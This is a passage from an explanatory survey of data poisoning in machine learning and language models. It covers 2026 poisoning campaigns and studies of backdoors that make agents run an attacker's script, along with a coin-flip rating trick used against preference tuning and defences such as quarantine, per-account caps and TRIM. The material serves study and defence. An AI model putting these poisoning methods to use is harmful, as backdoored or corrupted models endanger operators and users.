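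Public records contain few AI security incidents of any kind. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer et al., 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and listed 32. Many resulted from failures to follow ordinary security and privacy practices. Later that year, *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth et al., 2024) noted that nobody had proposed a system for collecting such incidents, although regulators were going to require records of AI safety failures.

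The AI Incident Database is larger, but its reports come from journalists, users and researchers (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025), so it mostly contains failures that outsiders can see. An operator that finds poisoned data in its training set has little reason to tell anyone, since the news would embarrass it and might help the next attacker.

A poisoning case becomes public only if someone notices a problem, traces it to an attacker and publishes it. Suppose attackers poison 100 models in a year. Operators notice a problem with 20 of them, trace half of those to an attacker, and publish one in ten of the cases they trace. The public hears about one case, just as it would if there had been a single attack and the operator had caught and disclosed it.

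There is some reason to think operators miss many attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models; Microsoft put the number at 25. Microsoft also reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but gave no figures. The interviews are old, and some operators have probably improved since. Still, poisoning is harder to recognise than a break-in, because a filter trained on false reports can look much like one receiving a new kind of spam.

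Users would notice large, obvious failures, as they noticed the sycophancy, so the scarcity of public cases is decent evidence that poisoning through user feedback rarely causes such failures. It is much weaker evidence about small or targeted changes, which could go unnoticed for months.

### Campaigns to poison AI in 2026

Some people now say openly that they want to poison AI systems. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, offers website owners links to a practically endless supply of bad training data, made up of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The owners hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect the data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports an insider's claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies. On their website, they say they want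 to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It wasn't clear at the launch how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the data out.

A Reddit group about poisoning AI also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In one coordinated campaign, posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the same claim. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the content clearly satirical.

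One person can get a similar result. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked him first among tech reporters who compete at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The page probably hadn't entered their training data that quickly. The chatbots more likely found it in a web search while answering, in which case it didn't poison the models. The same may be true of the rabies story.

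These campaigns show that many people want to corrupt AI systems, including people with nothing to gain financially. But the campaigns target public web pages, not the requests that an operator stores. The rabies story could still enter the training data indirectly if a chatbot repeats it to a user and the operator later trains on the logged conversation.

The same people could also open free accounts and send false ratings. If 46,000 people sent ten each, a limit of ten ratings per account wouldn't remove any of the 460,000. On a service as busy as Cursor's Tab, they would make up about 0.1% of a day's requests. But if these people all rated answers about one obscure subject, they could easily outnumber the honest users who had asked about it.

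## How much stored data an attacker must control

Relying on honest users to outnumber the liars works well when an attacker is trying to move an average, because the honest data dilutes the false data. In the cut-off example, the spammer's 300 false reports did almost no damage once the company had enough legitimate mail.

But an honest record dilutes poison only if it affects the same behaviour. In the filter that gives every word a weight, training changes a word's weight only when the word appears in a message. Suppose an attacker invents a phrase that no honest customer uses, adds it to spam whose other words score 2.2, and gets each message labelled "not spam". The phrase starts with a weight of zero, and each false label lowers it by 0.1 × p. If honest mail keeps the other weights where they were, the phrase cancels out the rest of the message after 31 false labels, and spam containing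 it gets through. The attacker needs 31 records whether the company trains on a thousand messages or a million, because no honest message contains the phrase and so none pushes its weight back up.

To get ordinary "winner" messages through, the attacker needs false labels on more than half of them, so every honest report about one increases the number of false labels he needs. Large language models are far more complicated than this filter, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out which of the two cases these models resemble.

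### 250 documents at every size

The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained from scratch language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

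The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked about as well on both.

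Model size and dataset size grew together in that comparison, so a larger model might have learned more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and again the amount of clean text made little difference.

In an experiment that needed less compute, the researchers varied the share of poisoned data directly. They continued training a half-trained model from Pythia, an open-source family, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. This time the trigger was supposed to make the model switch from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the rate. But when a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates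 to learn the behaviour.

Their fine-tuning tests are closer to retraining on stored requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they trained it through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Every dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The model learned from those refusals how to respond without the trigger, but none of them included the trigger, so they didn't counteract the poisoned examples. The invented phrase in the mail filter works for the same reason.

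Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model write gibberish or German, which are simple behaviours to learn. They left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, though more clean training did slowly weaken the German backdoor.

### Harder behaviour needs more poison

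*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October 2026, suggests that it does. The researchers built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, the huge collection from which a model first learns language, then put each model through three further stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

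In one set of runs, the researchers used a string of rare punctuation marks as the trigger and a model with 4 billion parameters. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1% (about 500,000 short documents), 0.8% at a rate of 0.01%, and 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents). They trained only one model at each rate and attribute the higher success rate at 0.0005% than at 0.01% to chance.

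So an attacker with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used got a much weaker effect. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the documents were shorter, and 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the earlier attack. Every model also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that the figure of 250 documents doesn't hold for every attack. An attacker who wants a specific command to survive several rounds of clean training has to supply more poisoned data than one who wants the model to produce gibberish.

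Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment too. At a rate of 0.1%, averaged over three runs, the punctuation trigger worked on 2.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 4.0% at 1.7 billion and 10.5% at 4 billion.

### From web pages to stored requests

Both studies assume that an attacker can get whole documents into a collection of web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that third parties can do this at a practical scale. It also warns that attackers may find it easier to saturate a language that has little text online. An attacker's documents can then make up a large share of the text in that language, even if they are a tiny share of the whole dataset.

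Someone who attacks a retraining loop sends his records straight to the company, so he doesn't need a crawler to find his page. He can also test each new version of the model through the same endpoint and adjust his next batch. Companies usually train on stored requests late in a model's development, so less clean training may follow to weaken the poison's effect. But the company knows which account sent each request and can limit how many records it takes from each account.

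The attacker may also control less of each record. A spammer writes the entire message that the mail filter trains on, while a chatbot user writes only the prompt and the model writes the reply. If the company trains on rated conversations, the user can reward a reply but can't dictate it, which seems to make planting false information much harder.

### A coin flip and a thumbs-up

*LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, tests a simple way around that obstacle. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies based on the result. For example, heads might mean stating that a "wag", a creature the researchers made up, is an animal from the African jungle, and tails might mean stating that no such species exists. The attacker presses thumbs-up if the model gives the false reply and thumbs-down if it gives the true one. The company stores the conversation and the rating, and later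 uses them for preference tuning.

Most of the experiments used a tuning method called KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative ratings. It compares the model during tuning with a copy of the original. For any reply, let

r = log(probability of the reply now / its probability in the original model).

For a reply that a user liked, training tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the function that turned the spam filter's scores into probabilities, β is a constant, and z is a baseline for how far the model has drifted in general. The loss falls as r rises, so training makes the reply more likely than it was. For a reply that a user disliked, the sign inside σ is reversed, and training makes it less likely.

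How hard a thumbs-up pushes depends on how sure the model already was. In a simplified case with only two possible replies, let a be the false reply's score minus the true reply's score, and let the model give the false one with probability p = σ(a). The slope of log p as a increases is 1 − p. If p is 0.99, the slope is 0.01, and another thumbs-up changes very little. If p is 0.01, the slope is 0.99, but the attacker sees the false reply only once in a hundred requests. The average push from a thumbs-up, per request sent, is therefore proportional to

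p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is either 0.01 or 0.99. By asking for a coin flip, the attacker gets about 25 times as much effect from each request.

The factor 1 − p seems to explain the strong signal better than the study's explanation, which attributes the signal to prompts for which r starts near zero. If tuning begins from the original model, r starts at zero for every reply, not only for those prompts.

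Models are reasonably good at simulating a coin flip. GPT-5 gave the planted reply 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check the coin flip and didn't train it. They built training sets that imitated a company's logs rather than attacking a live service, and mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary ratings from a public dataset.

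| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned examples | Test | False or insecure answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wags exist, coin flip alone | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 51% |
| Wags exist, coin flip followed by "What is a Wag?" | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 65% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 80.7% |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two | 73% |
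| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open request | 60% |
| False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about wags 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. Adding the plain question to the coin-flip prompt probably helped because it tied the false reply to the words an ordinary user would type. General ability hardly changed, and scores on a short test of academic knowledge stayed at around 60%.

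The two fake-news results are the best evidence here that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Cutting the poisoning rate from 10% to about 1%, while halving the number of poisoned examples, reduced the result only from 80.7% to 73%. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings about other subjects don't counteract them.

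If that held on a real service, a limit of ten ratings per account would be a weak defence, because an attacker could supply 100 ratings with ten accounts.

### Weaker results in open conversation

These numbers overstate the attack's power. Most of the tests offered the model two answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% means the model went from rejecting the claim that wags exist to having no clear preference. Only the 65% and the fake-news results show a clear preference for the false answer, and the model was already fairly uncertain about the news before the attack.

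The attack on facts largely failed on open questions, which are mostly what real users ask. After training on as many as 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still went back to what it had known before. After training on 10,000 examples with half of them poisoned, it gave the false information in 16% of its answers, but few attackers could supply half of a company's ratings.

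The failure came from the model's difficulty in applying what it had learned from a strange game to a normal question. Preference tuning itself can teach facts. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, without the coin flip, 200 examples were enough for the model to give them in 93% of its open answers.

Insecure code is the important exception. The researchers asked for Python programs that fetch data from a financial website, and rewarded answers containing the setting `verify=False`. This turns off the check that the program is talking to the real site, so someone on the same network could intercept the data. The poisoned model used the setting in 60% of its solutions to open requests. Its training data already contained plenty of code with this setting, so the attacker only had to make the model use it more often, whereas making it describe an animal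 that doesn't exist required overriding what it had learned.

All the trained models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, and companies may filter ratings in ways the researchers couldn't test. The ordinary ratings also came from a general dataset. On a busy service, many honest users would rate answers about the stock market, and some would press thumbs-down on fake news. Those ratings would help counteract the attacker's, but the experiment doesn't measure this effect.

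The tuning method also mattered a lot. The researchers repeated the wag experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other. They report 5% on open questions and 11% on the two-choice test, though it is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call this "comparable" to the KTO results, but either reading of the 11% is far below 51%.

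Another experiment found DPO hard to poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but that preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

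This is probably because DPO rewards a model for making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, which can happen even if the preferred reply becomes less common. Suppose a model gives a particular false reply 2% of the time and a particular true one 40% of the time. If tuning toward the false reply cuts these to 1% and 5%, the false reply becomes four times as likely relative to the true one, but users see it half as often. The remaining answers are worded in other ways.

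This gives operators some reason to prefer DPO for ratings from strangers, but it isn't a solution. Neither experiment tested an attacker who designed prompts specifically for DPO.

### Clean data can help the attacker, or limit him

In November 2026, *Homeopathic Learning* reported a case in which adding clean data made poisoning more effective, contrary to the assumption behind the dilution argument. The researchers trained models on sequences of numbers, some of them poisoned, and measured how often the models answered in German afterwards. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, never answered in German when trained on the poisoned examples alone. When they added clean number sequences written by the original model, the highest rate of German answers in each run was between 88% and 98%. With clean sequences from other sources, it was between 38% and 46%.

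This result should worry a company that trains on its own logs a little, because those logs also contain text written by an earlier version of its model. But the effect depended on the clean data being the same kind of data as the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number sequences with general questions and answers, the rate was zero, even when the original model had written the answers. An ordinary log is probably closer to that mixture.

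Dilution is much more reliable against an attacker who only wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. They compared each pair's perplexity on clean text and found that the damage followed an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

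where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training.

The values of a that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Simple theory predicts a = 2, because a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best setting the loss rises with the square of that distance. Under this theory, diluting the poison tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold.

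They explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that ignores extreme examples is protected from poison but loses the information in rare ones, and the best compromise produces a smaller exponent. For one plausible setting, the theory gives an exponent of 1.5 when data are plentiful and about 0.67 when the model has roughly as many parameters as examples. Diluting the poison tenfold with honest data would cut the damage by a factor of about 32 in the first case and by less than five in the second. Extra honest data would still help, but less than the simple theory suggests.

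Attackers of SpamBayes who wanted to disrupt legitimate mail in general had to control 1% of the training messages to get 36% of that mail misclassified. A backdoor attacker can succeed with far less because he doesn't try to change how the model treats anyone else's input.

### What theory can guarantee

Experiments show only whether particular attacks worked. Some researchers have tried to prove a limit on the harm any attacker could do, including one who watches the model and changes his plan after each update.

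*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee against data poisoning for models that learn from one record at a time. The guarantee is stronger because it covers an attacker who knows everything about the model's history. But it assumes that each record has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned, and that every poisoned record comes from a limited set of allowed values.

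The mail company's average score for legitimate messages shows how these assumptions work. Suppose honest reports average 2, no message can score above 10, and 1% of reports are false. The company updates its average by moving it slightly towards each new score. The attacker can do no better than to send messages scoring 10 every time, and in the long run the average will settle around

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08.

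With spam still averaging 8, the cut-off rises from 5 to 5.04. The attacker can't move the average further by changing the timing, and the size of the company's dataset doesn't matter. But if the attacker opens enough accounts to supply 20% of the reports, the average settles around 3.6 and the cut-off rises to 5.8. If message scores had no bounds, the attacker could raise the cut-off without limit.

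For more complicated learning rules, Bose and colleagues use a general bound. Let θ be the model's parameters, θ′ its parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the harm the model does. For any function λ that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters, the long-run average harm can't exceed the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + (expected value of λ(θ′)) − λ(θ),

taken over all parameters and all allowed poison. Over a long period, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, leaving the average harm, and an average can't be greater than the maximum. The difficulty is finding a λ that makes the bound low enough to be useful. So far the researchers can do this for estimating averages and for simple classifiers that add up weighted features. That might cover a basic spam filter, but not a chatbot.

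Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked at models that learn from a series of batches, as the mail company does each month. They ask whether the model's excess error will still shrink towards zero as more batches arrive. The answer depends on three properties of the attack:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it never exceeds some fixed number.
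- It is unbounded if the attacker's budget for altering a batch grows at least in proportion to the number of batches, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the alterations push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

| Attack | Can the operator guarantee that the model converges? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No |
| Frequent, unbounded and non-shifted | No |
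| Infrequent, even if unbounded | Yes, by checking each update |
| Frequent, bounded and non-shifted | Yes, and a suitable defence speeds it up |

A spammer who files 300 false reports every month is making a frequent, shifted attack. The company can't have a guarantee against such an attack because the false reports can look just like a genuine change in what customers consider spam. A filter that ignored every such change would be safe from him but would soon be out of date.

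If the attacks are infrequent, the company can look for unusually large changes to the model and reject the batches that caused them. However, a large change may occur either because the latest batch is poisoned or because a clean batch is correcting the effects of earlier poison. Hu and Duan distinguish the two cases by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels out everything before them.

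The results assume an attacker who can see the model and the data, so a real one would usually do less harm. Attacks of a type that no guarantee covers may still fail. The results apply to methods that train on each new batch while keeping the model close to its previous version, without going back to old records. The mail company keeps its old examples, which may help it, but the theory doesn't cover that. The theory also deals only with overall error, so a model could meet the guarantee and still contain a backdoor.

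### When the model can run commands

How much poisoned data an operator can tolerate depends on what the model can do. A backdoored mail filter lets some spam through, but a backdoored coding agent could give an attacker control of its user's computer.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, warns of this danger in post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable product. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. The report is about the supply chain, where a company uses data or models that someone else has tampered with. An operator that fine-tunes an agent on its stored requests also adds strangers' data during post-training. Some developers train new agents on recordings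 of older agents using live websites, so the people who write those sites can contribute data too.

Besides the rare punctuation, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by any file path containing the word "anthropic", which is unlikely to look suspicious. The attacker wouldn't need to send anything after the model's release, because the victim's own folders would set off the backdoor. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the agent with 4 billion parameters produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. It responded almost equally often to paths that had appeared in the poisoned text and to new ones.

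The wording of the poison made a big difference. Documents that stated the rule as if it were an ordinary fact, for example in a note about a software update, achieved the 92.7%, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent achieved only 3.2%. Later training taught the agent how to use its tools but never contradicted the false fact. A stranger could easily put a similar note in a request to a coding assistant, but nobody has shown that it would have the same effect if a company trained on the stored copy.

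The malicious command always fetched a script from the same address, so the attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again. Even a low success rate could then be useful, because an attacker may need only one success on a valuable machine. *AI Integrity* describes a hypothetical attack in a near future where AI writes roughly 95% of new code at top US technology companies. In this scenario, a handful of agents write most American code, so one poisoned agent could compromise software across the economy.

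Because no one knows how few records an attacker needs to control, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. An operator can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks don't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, and they would also catch harmful commands the agent produced by mistake.

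## Whether hostile records can be caught before training

Checking an agent's commands limits the damage after a model has learned something harmful, but an operator who trains on stored requests can also try to keep hostile records out of the training data. A live endpoint has to answer each request almost at once, while stored records can wait for days, so the operator has time to compare thousands of them with each other before training on any.

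### A quarantine for stored mail

The mail company could hold its stored messages in quarantine and put them through seven steps. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Keep the log and the training data in separate stores, and let only one reviewed program copy records across. If the serving code can't write to the training store, an attacker who breaks into the server can't edit the training data directly. He could still tamper with the log.
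2. Record the provenance of every message: the provider's account, the customer who pressed the button, the time, the source of the label, and the address of the server that delivered the message. A spammer can forge headers, but the provider's own mail server sees which address connected to it. Provenance blocks nothing by itself. It lets the company find an attacker's other records once it has found one.
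3. Hold each record for 14 days. In that time the company will close some abusive accounts, and other recipients may report the same message. The delay hinders quick attacks from new accounts and slows down an attacker who adjusts each batch after seeing what the last one did. A patient attacker can wait.
4. Cap the number of records from each source, which hinders flooding.
5. Get the label from someone the submitter doesn't control, such as a paid reviewer. This defeats false "not spam" reports. It does nothing about the dictionary attack, whose emails really are spam and carry the correct label.
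6. Have reviewers read a random sample, plus extra messages from suspicious groups, such as those that share a rare phrase and come mostly from new accounts. Reviewers should easily notice an email containing 90,000 unrelated words.
7. Copy a record into the training store only if it has passed every step. If a check crashes or times out, the record stays out, because an attacker may have built it to make the check fail.

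The holding period is a drawback for learned spam filters, which need updating daily or faster. The company could blocklist new spam campaigns within minutes, without retraining, and train the model on older mail.

Recording provenance also conflicts with privacy, so some chatbot companies strip user IDs from feedback. A compromise is to replace each ID with a code computed from it using a secret key. The company can then count an account's records, and delete them later, without storing the customer's identity beside the text.

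### Caps apply to accounts, not people

Suppose an attacker uses 200 accounts to supply 50 records each to a training set of 1,000,000. Those 10,000 records make up 1% of the set. A cap of five records per account cuts them to 1,000, or about 0.1%.

The cap helps a lot against an attacker trying to shift an average. But 1,000 records is four times the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in large language models, and about 32 times the 31 false labels that got an invented phrase past the simple mail filter. Even a cap of one would leave the attacker with 200 records.

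Lowering the cap on records per account mostly raises the price of an attack, but attacks that need few records stay cheap. If an account costs ten cents, placing 10,000 records costs $20 with a cap of 50 and $200 with a cap of five. Placing 31 records costs ten cents with the higher cap and 70 cents with the lower one.

The company applies its cap to each account because it can count accounts but not people, so one person who buys 200 accounts gets 200 allowances. It could group accounts that share a payment card, a network or a creation date, and cap each group. However, everyone at a university may share a few network addresses, so a strict group cap would also discard honest reports.

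Most requests come from mail providers, so a cap of five messages per provider would throw away nearly all the company's data. It would be better to apply the cap to each customer who presses the button. But the company relies on the provider to identify those customers, and a spammer posing as a small provider could invent thousands of them. The company therefore also needs to cap the total from any new provider.

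### How much a random sample finds

If reviewers read m records out of N, and k of the N are poisoned, the chance that they see at least one poisoned record is roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

Reviewers who read 1,000 records picked at random from a million have a 63% chance of seeing at least one poisoned record if 1,000 are poisoned, a 22% chance if 250 are, and a 3% chance if 31 are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 31, they would have to read about 92,000 records.

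Reviewers would also have to recognise a hostile message. A reviewer who sees one spam message with an odd phrase in it will probably label it as spam and move on. Grouping messages by shared phrases helps more than reading extra messages at random. If the company lists phrases that occur in at least 20 messages but come from fewer than 20 accounts, the 31 messages may form a single group that a reviewer can look at together. New products and newsletters will form similar groups, so the company can't reject every group automatically.

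### Testing what each message does to the filter

People can't read every record, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to sanitise training data. One is Reject on Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues proposed as a defence against their own attacks on SpamBayes.

To test a new message, the operator draws 20 stored messages at random as a training set and another 50 as a test set. He trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many test messages each filter gets wrong. He repeats this five times with fresh draws and rejects the new message if it adds too many errors on average. The training set has to be small because a single message can visibly change a filter trained on 21 messages, but not one trained on a million.

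Nelson and colleagues tested seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each test set had about 25 legitimate messages. On average, every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those two numbers caught all the attack emails and rejected no ordinary spam. The test was small, though, and it didn't measure how often the method would wrongly reject legitimate mail.

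The method works only if the damage shows up on messages the company already has. In the focused attack, the rival's bid hasn't arrived yet, so the test messages contain few of its distinctive words and the poison looks harmless. The method should also miss a backdoor, because no legitimate message contains the trigger.

The method also works only on records that each have a large effect on the model. A dictionary email does, because a single message can contain most of the words in the language. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tried the method on models that predict numbers, where each record has much less effect. In one comparison, the model's error was 18% higher with the method than with no defence. Each message also needs five extra rounds of training, which is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large language model.

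### Letting slices of time vote

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, worked on sensors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. The researchers had no clean traffic to start from and far too many packets to label by hand, so they used the data to clean itself:

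1. Split the first 300 hours of traffic into 100 blocks of three hours each, and train a small model on each block.
2. Have all 100 models label every packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal.
3. Give each packet a score equal to the share of models that called it abnormal. The researchers also tried giving more weight to models trained on more packets.
4. Remove packets whose score is above a threshold V, and train the final sensor on the rest.

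The method relies on attacks being brief. Suppose V is 0.35 and an attack appears in ten of the 100 blocks. The ten models trained on those blocks may classify it as normal, but the other 90 flag it as abnormal, so it scores 0.90 and the operator removes it. If the attack appears in 70 blocks, only 30 models flag it, so it scores 0.30 and stays. The operator can remove an attack only if it has contaminated less than a fraction 1 − V of the models.

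A sensor called Anagram detected none of the attacks in traffic from three real servers when Cretu and colleagues trained it on the raw data. After they sanitised the data, it detected all of them, but false alarms rose from 0.01–0.07% of packets to 0.10–0.34%. On the busiest server, 0.10% of 775,000 packets is about 775 false alarms, against 99 real attack packets. A second sensor, Payl, improved less, reaching 61% to 87% detection, because cleaner training data can't make up for a sensor that is bad at telling attacks from normal traffic.

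The researchers then tested a long-lasting attack by putting the same hostile packet into every block and into the data for the final sensor. Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. But when the researchers put 20 differently disguised pieces of attack code into each block, the models still flagged all 100 new samples as abnormal, presumably because no single version appeared often enough to look normal.

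For persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues suggested that several sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker who has made one site accept his packets may not have done so everywhere. In tests with one poisoned site and two clean ones, detection at the poisoned site returned to 100%. A quick way of combining the models took under half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms. A slower method avoided the increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. However, a dishonest partner could describe a site's normal traffic as abnormal and get it removed.

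This method would hinder a spammer who sends 31 poisoned messages in one afternoon. It would be less effective against one who files 300 similar false reports every month, because his reports would appear in every slice and come to look like normal mail. The mail company would also lose some good data, because every model trained before a newsletter existed would flag its first issues as abnormal.

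### Discarding the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM for regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a price. The operator has N records and believes p of them are poisoned. TRIM fits a model to a random selection of N − p records, measures how far each of the N records is from the model's prediction, and refits the model to the N − p closest. It repeats the last two steps until the error stops changing.

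The simplest regression model predicts the average for every record, so the cut-off example can show how TRIM works. Suppose 300 of the company's 900 legitimate messages score 1, 300 score 2 and 300 score 3. The spammer adds 300 false reports that score 6. A random 900 of these 1,200 records will average about 3. The false reports are 3 points from that average and the legitimate messages are at most 2 points from it, so TRIM discards the false reports. The average returns to 2 and the cut-off returns from 5.5 to 5.

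The researchers tested TRIM on models predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training data. Without a defence, their strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by as much as 155.7. With one type of model and 20% poison, it changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half the patients. With TRIM, the error in every test was at most 1% higher than without poison.

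These are very good results, but TRIM needs mostly clean data and a value for p, and an operator may not have either. If the operator's estimate of p is too low, some poison stays in the data. If it's too high, TRIM also discards the most unusual honest records.

TRIM also comes with a guarantee. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. For plain linear regression, the best fit TRIM could find has a mean squared error on some share 1 − α of the clean records that is at most

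1 / (1 − α)

times the error of a model trained without poison. With α = 0.2, that means an error at most 1.25 times as high on 80% of the clean records. TRIM may not find the best possible fit, although it usually did well in the tests. And the guarantee covers only 80% of the clean records, so an attacker who wants wrong predictions for a small group of people might still get them.

A spammer who knows about TRIM can also exploit it. Suppose he sends 300 messages that score 3, as a third of the honest ones do. The filter accepts them as legitimate mail, so he doesn't need any false reports. The average score of all 1,200 messages is 2.25, and TRIM discards the messages furthest from it, which are the 300 honest ones that score 1. The average of the rest is 2.67. Another round discards the same messages, so the process stops with a cut-off of 5.33. Without TRIM, the cut-off would have been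 5.13. This attack is weaker than the original one, which moved the cut-off to 5.5, but TRIM makes it more effective than it would be with no defence.

### Poison built to look ordinary

Most sanitisation methods assume that poison lies far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out. The argument for this is reasonable, because a record that looks just like the clean ones shouldn't change the model much. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested how well the assumption holds when the attacker plans for the defence.

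They tested five automatic checks on linear classifiers:

| What the check discards | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|
| Records far from the average of their class | Search for the most damaging record within the allowed distance |
| Records far from that average along the line joining the two classes | Same search, with both limits |
| Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Choose a bad model in advance and build records that fit it |
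| Records that don't follow the main patterns in the data | Send many similar records, which become one of the patterns |
| Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Send many similar records, so that each has close neighbours |

A small amount of poison barely moves the class averages, so the attacker can work out the limits in advance and stay inside them. A tight cluster of hostile records can distort the other three checks, and clustering need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and under some conditions, copies of two distinct records can have the same effect as any more varied set of the same size. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add small random changes to each copy.

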